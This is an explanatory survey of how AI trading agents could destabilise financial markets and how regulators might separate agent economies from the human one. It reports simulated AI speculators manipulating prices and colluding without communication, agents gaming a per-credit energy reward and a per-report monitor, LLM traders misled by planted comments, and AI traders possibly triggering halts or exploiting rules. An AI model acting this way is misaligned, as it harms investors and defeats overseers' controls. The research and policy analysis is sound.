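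Varied settings work much like Huberman and Hogg's mix of programs with newer and older information, because some agents sell later than others or not at all. In the full simulation, varied settings helped most with volatility targets, where every agent detects the same rise in volatility even if trading is slower. Spreading trades over several days helped most with loss limits, which otherwise make agents sell half their holdings at once. Kohli's simplified algebra had suggested that varied settings would help more with loss limits and spreading trades more with volatility targets.

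The simulation leaves out much of a real market. Its agents follow fixed rules and don't run on language models. Other investors appear only in the formula for prices, so nobody looks for bargains in a crash or sells ahead of the agents. The size of the danger is also uncertain, since the worst falls averaged 1.41 percent in one set of runs and 1.95 percent in another with the same settings. The percentage reductions are more reliable, because Kohli compared runs with identical clients and underlying share returns.

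### Why everyone might choose the same model

A monoculture can leave its users worse off even if nothing goes wrong and each had good reasons for choosing it. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves this for two firms that are hiring. Each firm can rank candidates with its own recruiter or with a more accurate algorithm that both can use. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate on its list who is still available.

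Suppose two firms are hiring, and one candidate is outstanding while the rest are equally ordinary. Each firm's recruiter ranks her first half of the time, independently of the other, and the algorithm ranks her first 70 percent of the time. Any ranking that doesn't put her first puts her far down the list. If both firms use the algorithm, one of them hires her 70 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent if both use recruiters, since only one recruiter needs to rank her first.

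The firms would still choose the algorithm. The table shows one firm's chance of hiring her, averaged over who goes first.

| | Rival uses the algorithm | Rival uses a recruiter |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses the algorithm | 35% | 52.5% |
| Firm uses a recruiter | 32.5% | 37.5% |

Each firm does better using the algorithm whatever its rival does, but both would do better if neither used it. The firms are in a prisoner's dilemma, like IBM's pricing programs. When both use the algorithm, the second firm takes the next name on the same list without getting a new opinion.

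Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, proved that the price of anarchy in such hiring markets is at most 2, for any number of firms and sources of advice. In the example, the best arrangement is for one firm to use the algorithm and the other a recruiter. That arrangement finds the candidate 85 percent of the time, so the price of anarchy is 85/70, or about 1.2. The bound holds only if each source is more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than wrongly. Otherwise the loss can be unlimited. The bound is also of little use for understanding crashes, because one firm's hiring doesn't lower the value of the other firm's staff.

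Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, tested what happens when a shared source is wrong. In their simulated market, a share's true value jumps from 100 to 120 and later drops to 90. The price followed the true value more closely when language models replaced traders who acted at random, and most closely when all the traders were language models.

The researchers then showed every agent eight comments claiming that the estimate of the share's value was 25 to 30 percent too high. In markets made up entirely of language models, pricing errors grew to between five and seven times the baseline. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction only 42 percent of the time. The comments also told agents to trade on the lower estimate, so the experiment partly measured how readily the models follow instructions.

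Kohli's value for agreement between models comes from another experiment by Ross and colleagues, in which seven models responded to 64 market situations. They removed the part of each trade explained by the gap between price and value, then compared what was left. Averaging over many models could remove only about half of this remaining variation. More capable models agreed more with one another, whether or not they came from the same company. All 21 pairs came from the same seven models, so the link with capability is less certain than the reported statistics imply.

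### AI investors in a fund run

Even copies of one model don't always act alike. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a working paper from the European Central Bank, had AI agents decide whether to withdraw money from an investment fund. Thirty of its 50 investors can withdraw $1 each now or wait for a later payment. To pay each early leaver, the fund has to sell $1.25 of assets, so withdrawals hurt those who stay. If $W$ investors withdraw, each of the others receives

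$$\frac{50 - 1.25\,W}{50 - W} \times r,$$

where $r$ is what they would get if nobody withdrew. With $r = \$1.10$, staying pays $1.10 if everyone stays but only about $0.92 if 20 investors leave. An investor should therefore stay only if fewer than 14 others leave. For any $r$ between $1 and about $1.53, both a full run and no run are equilibria.

Q-learning agents, which learn by trial and error, all withdrew when $r$ was below about $1.12 and all stayed when it was higher. In this middle range, some of the thirty copies of the language model DeepSeek-R1 withdrew and others stayed, even though they had identical prompts. Their written reasoning showed different expectations about what the other copies would do.

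Anand and colleagues then replaced the certain return with a gamble that had the same average payoff but might leave investors who stayed with nothing. The language models behaved almost exactly as before, but the Q-learners now withdrew even when staying was clearly better.

The cause is the hot stove effect, named after Mark Twain's remark about a cat that gets burned once and never sits on a stove again. Suppose staying is worth $1.60 on average, but the fund pays nothing one time in five. Each failure lowers a Q-learner's estimate by a tenth, so five failures in a row take an estimate of $1.60 below the certain $1 from withdrawing. The agent then withdraws nearly every time, so it rarely gets the payoffs from staying that would correct its estimate.

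Giving each language model a slightly different private estimate of the fund's return made the models more predictable. Each reasoned that the others would withdraw if their estimates fell below a threshold, and the models' behaviour closely matched economic theory. In Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Q&A* (2025), Sophia Kazinnik, one of the researchers, calls language models the safer choice for financial stability. But the main experiments used a single language model that made each decision once, while many real investors would see prices fall and decide again.

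### Speculators who coordinate without talking

AI traders might also deliberately cause a crash to profit from it. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) studies a market with a few well-informed speculators and a group of investors who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall. The speculators learn by trial and error and can plan ahead. They learned to push the price away from the share's true value together, wait for the other investors to follow, and then reverse their trades at a profit. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) attributes this research to Winston Dou and Itay Goldstein.

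For example, speculators might sell shares worth $100 each at an average of $98. The falling price makes other investors sell, and the speculators buy the shares back at an average of $94. They earn $4 a share, partly at the expense of investors who sold at low prices.

Such a scheme is hard to sustain. Once the price is far from its true value, each speculator has an incentive to take its profit before the others. If the price never moves far, there is little to gain and no good way to punish a speculator that abandons the scheme. The simulated speculators overcame both problems without communicating, by responding to price movements. They destabilised the market when enough other investors followed price trends.

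Kohli's agents also follow trends, because their risk rules make them sell after prices fall. Kohli's simulation leaves out speculators who might profit by predicting those sales and selling first. Varied thresholds would make the sales harder to predict.

Aldridge describes earlier work in which Dou and co-authors found that AI traders could also earn excess profits by underreacting to information. As with pricing programs, the cause could be the threat of punishment by rivals or a shared learning bias, which can arise even in an efficient market. Aldridge notes that the usual argument for why markets work well despite naive traders assumes that the traders' mistakes are independent.

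### What real funds show so far

Evidence from real funds is still too weak to show whether advisers that use AI tend to sell at the same time. Meng and Chen (2026), in *AI Disclosures and Fund Return Comovement*, examined brochures from 1,067 US investment advisers and found that 163 disclosed using AI or machine learning for investment research or decisions. The returns of funds run by these advisers did not move together more closely than those of other funds. During market stress in March 2020, August 2024 and April 2025, the shares they sold overlapped slightly more than those sold by other funds, but each difference could be due to chance.

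A brochure doesn't show which model an adviser uses, or whether the model makes any decisions. The classification is also unreliable, because a second AI model given the same passages often gave different results for which advisers disclosed AI use. The study therefore neither confirms nor rules out the danger of advisers all selling at once.

Many individual investors already use AI for advice. Kohli cites a March 2026 survey of 938 US investors in which 62 percent said they used AI tools for investment decisions and 22 percent used them to help with their portfolios. But getting advice from a chatbot is different from letting an agent trade, and people who get the same advice may act on it at different times or ignore it. Breeden (2026) writes in *Agents of change* that professional firms still use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research.

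### The Bank of England's warning

Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, gave that speech on 30 June 2026. She warned that AI agents that respond in the same way to the same triggers "could amplify volatility in stress", especially if their goals drift from the original ones. The possible safeguards she mentioned included building public policy aims into agents' objectives and adding kill switches that could limit or stop trading across the market if faulty models caused a meltdown. Kohli's cap is a milder version of a kill switch that slows the agents' trading without stopping it, whereas existing trading halts stop everyone from trading.

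Seers (2026), reporting for Reuters, described the speech as a possible shift towards rules specific to AI. Breeden's wording was more cautious. She said existing rules were not designed for autonomous agents, that it was probably unrealistic for a person to check every action, and that more sophisticated rules "may be needed".

Parliament's Treasury Committee accused the Bank of England of taking a "wait and see" approach to AI in finance. Breeden rejected this in a letter of 1 April, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026). Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that the Bank's tests would focus on herding that could worsen selloffs.

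Some of this testing takes place in a joint project with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) explains that the partners will compare simulated fund managers that run on language models with others that follow fixed rules, to find out what makes their decisions more or less alike. The topics also include market stress and ways to change the agents' behaviour. The project began in June 2026 and plans to produce a report on a proof of concept, so any rules informed by it are probably some way off.

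Breeden notes that the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators across countries, opened a consultation on responsible AI use on 10 June. A week later, G7 leaders asked their finance ministers and central banks to discuss the risks further.

### Why advisers won't fix it themselves

Suppose automatic rules at many firms set off a wave of selling, and the price of a $100 share falls by $1 a day for five days. An adviser that sells everything on the first day gets $99 a share. One that sells a fifth each day gets an average of $97. If the slower adviser manages only 2 percent of AI-run savings, selling slowly hardly reduces the overall fall, and its clients get $2 a share less than the faster adviser's clients.

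If every adviser sold more slowly, prices would fall less and clients could be better off. In Kohli's simulation, spreading all agents' trades over five days improved clients' risk-adjusted results by the equivalent of 0.4 percent a year. But Kohli applied each remedy to all agents at once and did not test whether a single adviser would gain by adopting it alone.

Clients can compare their losses with those at a rival firm, but they can't see how much of a crash their own adviser prevented. An adviser that wants to attract clients this quarter therefore has a reason to offer automatic protection and sell as quickly as possible. Varied thresholds are also hard to explain, because two clients with the same tolerance for risk could get different results. A requirement on every firm would remove the disadvantage of acting alone. Kohli suggests that regulators treat the settings of client-protection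 rules as a matter of financial stability, while still giving every client a limit on risk.

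## Proposals to separate the AI agent economy from the human one

Kohli's remedies would change how AI advisers trade but leave them in the same market as everyone else. A more drastic approach is to put barriers between the agents' markets and the human economy, so that a crash among agents does less harm outside. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, sets out such a plan. It uses the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets where AI agents trade with one another. A sandbox economy's permeability is how freely money, goods and shocks pass between it and the human economy.

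### Four kinds of agent economy

Agent economies differ in permeability and origin. Some emerge as people adopt agents, and others are intentional, meaning somebody designs them for a purpose. The table gives an example of each combination, though the emergent, impermeable one is hypothetical.

| | Permeable | Impermeable |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional | The one real market in Anthropic's Project Deal, where agents traded employees' belongings | The other three copies of that market, whose deals nobody carried out |
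| Emergent | Shopping agents that buy from ordinary shops with their owners' money | Agents of different firms that start paying each other in computing credits no shop accepts |

Tomašev and colleagues expect that, unless somebody intervenes, an agent economy will emerge on its own and be highly permeable, with agents joining the existing human economy. They don't want to seal it off completely either, since an agent economy that exchanged nothing with the human one would be useless. They suggest a partial barrier, such as a special currency for agents that their owners can change into ordinary money only within limits.

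Suppose agents hold credits worth $1 billion, and their owners can exchange at most 2 percent of them for dollars each day. If a faulty program halves the credits' value in an afternoon, owners can take out no more than $20 million that day, which gives regulators time to investigate. But the losses can still reach the human economy, because the owners are $500 million poorer and any who borrowed dollars against their credits may default.

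No single company can create such a barrier. If one firm's shopping agent could spend only special credits, customers would switch to a rival whose agent pays in dollars. Tomašev and colleagues therefore call permeability a collective property, which people can change only by acting together.

### An auction with equal budgets

In Project Deal, people with weaker agents got worse prices. Tomašev and colleagues fear that such gaps will grow when agents negotiate far more often than people can. Their remedy, taken from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, is to give every user the same amount of a virtual currency, which the users' agents spend on bids for shared resources such as computing time or data. The result is fair by Dworkin's envy test if no user would rather have another user's purchases and leftover currency than their own.

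Suppose Ana and Ben each have 100 credits, and their agents bid for 100 hours of computing and 100 searches of a database. An hour is worth 3 points to Ana and 1 to Ben, and a search is worth 1 point to Ana and 3 to Ben. Each agent divides its credits between the two resources. The auction splits each resource in proportion to the credits bid on it.

| How the agents bid | Ana gets | Ben gets | Value to Ana | Value to Ben | What Ana's share would be worth to Ben |
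|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both put everything on their owner's favourite | 100 hours | 100 searches | 300 | 300 | 100 |
| Only Ana's agent anticipates the other's bid | 100 hours, 50 searches | 50 searches | 350 | 151 | 249 |
| Both adjust until neither can gain | 75 hours, 25 searches | 25 hours, 75 searches | 250 | 250 | 150 |

With simple bids, the auction passes the test. In the second row, Ana's agent guesses that Ben's will spend everything on searches, so it bids 99 credits for searches and 1 for the hours, which nobody else bids for. Ben envies Ana, although they had equal budgets and paid the same price per unit. He could have afforded everything she got, but his agent didn't bid for the hours.

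If the auction is repeated until neither agent can gain by changing its bid, the envy disappears. But this only works if Ben's agent can find the better bid, and it leaves both owners with less than they got from simple bidding.

Agents can also differ in how well they use what they win. If Ana's agent did twice as much work in an hour, the simple bids would bring her 600 points and Ben 300. The auction would still pass the test, because the hours would be worth only 100 points to Ben with his own agent. So equal budgets don't guarantee equal results, even when no one envies anyone else.

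Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They add that people without agents would need some other way to have their preferences counted. The scheme also depends on the barrier around the sandbox, because budgets stop being equal as soon as rich users can buy extra credits with dollars.

### Mission economies

A community could also use a special currency to pay agents for work towards a shared goal. Tomašev and colleagues call this a mission economy, following the economist Mariana Mazzucato. They suggest small trials first, such as running a university's energy grid, managing a city's delivery vehicles or sharing water among farms.

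The difficulty is paying for the goal itself rather than for something that resembles it. Suppose a university wants to reduce electricity use at 6 p.m., when demand is highest. It pays each building's agent one credit for every kilowatt-hour less that the building uses between 6 and 7 than between 5 and 6. A building that normally uses 100 kilowatt-hours an hour can cut its use to 80 in the later hour and earn 20 credits. If its agent also raises use in the earlier hour to 140, it earns 60 credits, but total use over the two hours rises from 180 to 220. Chen and colleagues' simulated monitor had the same kind of incentive when it was paid per report, and it produced repeats.

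Somebody also has to choose the mission. If the university's finance office sets it, agents may save money by turning down the heating in student rooms. Tomašev and colleagues assume that a mission comes from consensus and a democratic process, but agreeing on a broad aim doesn't settle details like these. They also cite critics of mission-led policy, who warn that it relies too much on central authorities, favours chosen industries and can harm other goals. For example, an environmental mission might hold back growth in poorer countries.

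The researchers suggest that agents may be easier to coordinate than people because their motives are simpler and more predictable. This is a conjecture, and Chen and colleagues show that even a simple motive can produce unwanted behaviour.

### Identity, reputation and oversight

Agents in a sandbox need a way to decide whom to trust. Tomašev and colleagues propose digital certificates, which would work as follows for an agent that sells used phones.

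1. A marketplace signs a certificate stating that the agent has completed 500 sales.
2. The agent keeps the certificate and can show it to buyers on other marketplaces.
3. A buyer's agent checks the signature, which reveals whether anyone has altered the certificate.

The buyer still has to trust the marketplace that signed it. Regulators could cancel the certificates of agents that break the rules, or even ban trade with unregistered ones.

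Equal budgets also require proof that each account belongs to a different person. Otherwise, someone could open 1,000 accounts and collect 100,000 credits. Proposed checks include iris scans and vouching by people whose identity is already established. Another technique, the zero-knowledge proof, lets an agent show that it can afford a purchase without revealing its total budget. This would help a buyer like the one in Erdogan and colleagues' example, whose agent must hide the most it would pay.

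Because people can't watch every trade, the oversight system has three levels. Programs monitor the market and flag suspicious trades, other programs freeze accounts and gather evidence, and human experts judge the hardest cases. Suppose agents make a million trades an hour, the first level flags one in a thousand, and the second level resolves 95 percent of those. That leaves people 50 cases an hour to judge. If trading grows a hundredfold, they have 5,000 an hour, unless the programs resolve a larger share.

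### When agents misread their owners

Hadfield and Koh explain why an agent's mistakes can affect people who have never used an agent. Nobody can describe all their preferences to an agent, so it will sometimes buy the wrong thing. If many agents make similar mistakes, those mistakes change prices, which no longer reflect what people want.

Suppose 100 travellers want a quiet hotel room on the same night, and there are 50 such rooms. The most each would pay varies evenly from $0 to $200, so the price that fills the rooms is $100. If one traveller's agent overestimates what quiet is worth to its owner, the owner may overpay, but the price hardly moves. If every agent overestimates it by $40, the price rises to $140. The same 50 travellers get the rooms, but 20 of them pay more than the room is worth to them. A traveller who books without an agent also faces the higher price.

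Prices stay accurate if each buyer is small and the agents' errors are independent and average out to zero. In the hotel example, the price would then stay close to $100, although some rooms would still go to the wrong people. These conditions fail if many agents run on the same model or a hotel website misleads them all. However, Hadfield and Koh cite a model in which agents' errors lower prices enough to leave consumers better off overall.

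Owners can also cause harm by choosing their agents' preferences strategically. A stubborn negotiator often gets a better deal, so each side has a reason to use one. If a deal would bring a total gain of $100 but each agent insists on at least $60 of it, they won't reach a deal.

In an earlier version of their chapter, Hadfield and Koh describe a more extreme model by Ely and Szentes, in which machines can make either goods for people or copies of themselves. Some machines copy themselves faster than others, and buyers can't reliably tell them apart. The fast copiers take over, until the whole economy is machines making machines and people consume nothing. The model shows that an economy's outcome can depend heavily on whether agents can be identified, but it doesn't estimate how likely this outcome is.

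Hadfield and Koh conclude that agents need institutions like those people and firms already have. A company must register with a state before it can sue or be sued, which makes others more willing to sign contracts with it. Agents have no comparable system, and there are two main ways to create one.

- Every agent could have a registered person or firm that is legally responsible for everything it does. But the law rarely holds people liable for harm they could not foresee, and an instruction such as "go make $1 million" leaves a great deal unforeseen.
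- Agents could become legal persons, as corporations are, with assets that a court can seize. An agent with $1,000 that caused $50,000 of damage would still leave its victim with most of the loss, so this would probably require minimum assets or insurance.

Tomašev and colleagues add that when many agents cause harm together, the law could treat the group as a single entity, since it may be impossible to tell which agent was at fault.

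Records of past behaviour discourage cheating, but a permanent record could exclude an agent forever because of one accident, and could steer all business to a few agents with long histories. Hadfield and Koh also suggest licences for agents in fields such as law and finance, and rules that confine some agents to approved platforms, which would separate those agents from the rest of the economy without a special currency.

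### Brunnermeier's case for separate markets

In August 2026, Princeton economist Markus Brunnermeier presented a more pessimistic argument to central bankers at their annual meeting in Jackson Hole, Wyoming. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (2026), he argues that AI agents may learn to predict people while people remain unable to predict them, which he calls "asymmetric understanding". The models learn from a vast record of human writing, but nobody can fully translate their decision rules into human concepts.

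Brunnermeier's example is a 2016 match in the board game Go between the program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. Commentators took the program's 37th move in the second game for a mistake and understood only later how strong it was. He accepts that the asymmetry ended once they understood the move, but in a financial market, understanding could come too late. Traders who can't tell why a price is falling are reluctant to buy, so there could be fewer buyers in a crash.

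Asymmetric understanding would also make the Lucas critique harder to answer. Economists usually respond to it by modelling people's underlying goals, which change less than their habits. An AI agent's goals are hidden inside its model, and a new prompt or further training can change its behaviour.

Brunnermeier proposes two separate trading venues, a slow one with simple orders and a fast one dominated by AI. If trading on the fast venue broke down, people could continue on the slow one, and having it would also keep their skills in use. He thinks this would make a kill switch for AI trading more credible, because a regulator could move essential trades to the slow venue before switching the programs off. Programs now provide most of the buying and selling that keeps markets liquid, so switching them off without this fallback could make a crisis worse. Ordinary trading halts would be less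 reliable, since AI traders might learn to trigger them to lock out rivals.

Separation could make trading much more expensive. Under the square-root law in Kohli's simulation, a sale that lowers the price by 1 percent in a single market would lower it by about 3.2 percent on a venue with a tenth of the trading volume. Arbitrageurs who traded on both venues would reduce this cost by keeping prices in line, but their trading would also let a crash spread to the smaller venue. In the flash crash of 2010, arbitrageurs carried the selling from futures to shares.

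Brunnermeier also wants central banks and regulators to use simpler rules, because detailed ones give AI agents more to exploit. Suppose a bank must hold $8 of capital for every $100 of risky assets, but only $2 for every $100 of assets that the rules classify as safe. With $10 of capital, it can hold $125 of risky assets or $500 of safe ones. An agent that finds a risky asset that the rules classify as safe can therefore hold four times as much of it. A flat requirement of $5 for every $100 of assets removes this opportunity but, as Brunnermeier acknowledges, makes safe lending more expensive.

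A central bank could no longer protect itself by being deliberately vague, because AI agents could infer its hidden rules from its past decisions. Brunnermeier thinks only genuinely random choices within published limits would remain unpredictable. He also suggests that central banks could bypass markets and intervene more directly in credit. The journalist Ann Saphir points out that Kevin Warsh, the chairman of the US Federal Reserve, and many of his counterparts would prefer not to do this.

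In his formal reply, *Discussion of Brunnermeier’s “Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance”*, Raghuram Rajan of the University of Chicago asks whether the contest is between humans and AI, since each side will have both. Brunnermeier expects agents to keep their advantage even if central banks use AI too, because agents can study a central bank's published speeches and minutes while their own methods stay hidden.

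Rajan also notes that regulators already deal with people and firms they don't fully understand. They require banks to hold capital, traders to post collateral, and managers to share in losses. These tools don't depend on predicting a trader's next move, so they could work for AI agents too. But they cover only losses of roughly the size regulators expect, and Brunnermeier argues that those expectations may become unreliable.

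Rajan thinks the greatest danger may be that AI agents act alike, as investors with portfolio insurance did in 1987. When he asked three chatbots to make "Mary had a little lamb" more elegant, each produced a different version. But this is weak evidence about how they would trade, and Ross and colleagues found that different companies' models often agreed in trading. Rajan concludes that policy changes need more experience and debate. Brunnermeier calls his own proposals speculative and thinks the benefits of AI in finance probably outweigh the risks.

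### What firms are building

Companies are mostly making it easier for agents to trade in the ordinary economy. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol connects agents to outside tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent lets agents from different companies communicate. The Agent Payments Protocol adds secure payments to Agent2Agent, according to *Holos* (2026). *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that control their own cryptocurrency wallets, trade on blockchains and pay for outside services.

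These protocols increase permeability, since an agent that can pay any shop can also pass its mistakes on to any shop. But they also supply some of what Tomašev and colleagues want for oversight, because shops need to verify that a payment is genuine and that the agent's owner authorised it.

Some barriers are appearing for commercial reasons. *The Agentic Economy* (Rothschild et al., 2025) contrasts an open "web of agents", in which any agent can deal with any other, with "agentic walled gardens", in which a company decides which agents can take part. Its example of a walled garden comes from Meta, which in March 2025 gave businesses free customer-service agents that only people on Meta's platforms could use.

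| Arrangement | What it keeps apart | Who controls the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox with its own currency | Agents' money and ordinary money | Regulators or communities |
| Two trading venues | AI-dominated trading and slower human trading | Financial regulators |
| Walled garden | A platform's agents and outside agents | The platform |
| Open web of agents | Nothing | No single company |

A walled garden can keep out competitors while letting money and losses pass freely into the human economy. This is a different kind of separation from the one Tomašev and colleagues want. They call for open standards to prevent walled gardens, so they want a barrier around the agent economy but few barriers within it.

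### Amazon against Perplexity

A dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity tested how far a platform can keep agents out. Perplexity's Comet browser has an assistant that can shop on Amazon for users. In March 2026 Amazon won a court order that barred the assistant from customers' accounts, but a federal appeals court cancelled the order on 4 August.

The case depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers under anti-hacking law. According to Rijo's *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (2026), the assistant runs in a browser on the user's computer, sends screenshots to Perplexity and receives instructions back. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The court therefore decided that the user was accessing Amazon, with the assistant as a tool. It also said that a ban "would impair consumer choice", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against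 Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

Amazon asked the full court to reconsider and called the assistant "uniquely reckless", as Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reports. On 10 September the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

The ruling makes the boundary around Amazon more permeable but doesn't remove it. The case returned to the lower court, and Amazon can still set rules for agents in its terms of service. A court might also rule differently on an agent that ran on its maker's servers and contacted Amazon from there, since this decision relied on how Comet works.

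Amazon's concern about reckless agents may be sincere, but platforms also have a financial reason to exclude them. *Agentic Web* (2025) warns that agents threaten the advertising that pays for much of the consumer web. Judges and regulators therefore have to ask whether a barrier said to protect customers also protects the platform's income.

### Where business interests help and hurt

Businesses have good reasons to adopt some safeguards. Rothschild and co-authors note that a closed platform can screen out fraudulent agents, make reliable ones easier to find and insure customers against agents' mistakes. A platform that sells such insurance pays for the mistakes, so it gains from limiting what agents can spend and keeping good records. But it has little reason to prevent losses to people who aren't its customers, such as losses from many agents selling at once. Google's blindness cost also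 left out harm to others.

Platforms have a commercial reason not to share reputations. Suppose a seller's good ratings on one platform bring in an extra $2 per sale, and the seller makes 10,000 sales a year. Moving to a platform where those ratings don't count would cost the seller $20,000 a year until it earned new ones. The first platform can raise its annual fees by almost that much without losing the seller. Portable certificates would take away this pricing power, so the platforms with the most ratings have the least reason to issue them.

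Launch speed is another source of conflict. A company that waits for rivals and regulators to agree on a registry gives competitors time to win its customers. Brunnermeier describes how an early lead can grow, because companies use what they learn from users' prompts to improve their agents, which attracts more users. He would also forbid the release of any AI model until regulators had a more capable one, so the company with the best model would have to wait until someone supplied regulators with a better one.

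Brunnermeier wants early rules that make it easy to switch AI companies or return to older models. Rajan cautions that if such rules make models more alike, customers will depend less on any one company, but the models may be more likely to fail in the same way.

### Lost trade and weak borders

Barriers also prevent useful trade every day, while a crash may never come. Suppose a barrier costs $1 billion a year in lost trade and would reduce the damage from a crash by $20 billion. It is worth having only if such crashes happen more than once every 20 years on average. Nobody has reliable figures for any of these numbers. The trials that Tomašev and colleagues propose could measure the lost trade, but a trial such as a campus energy market would reveal little about the damage from a rare crash.

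Agents can also move their business abroad. If one country bans unregistered agents, its residents could still use an agent that holds cryptocurrency and buys from foreign sellers. The country's own sellers would lose those customers, which would give them a reason to oppose the ban. A government may also struggle to enforce its rules on a foreign AI company if the country's banks depend on that company's models and have no replacement.

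Brunnermeier recommends that central banks in different countries work together on a stress test in which a widely used AI model fails or its maker suddenly withdraws it. Banks would have to show that they could switch to another model or an older version and keep their essential services running. Unlike a separate currency or trading venue, this test would not require anyone to give up trade, so regulators could run it before they agree on where to put barriers.
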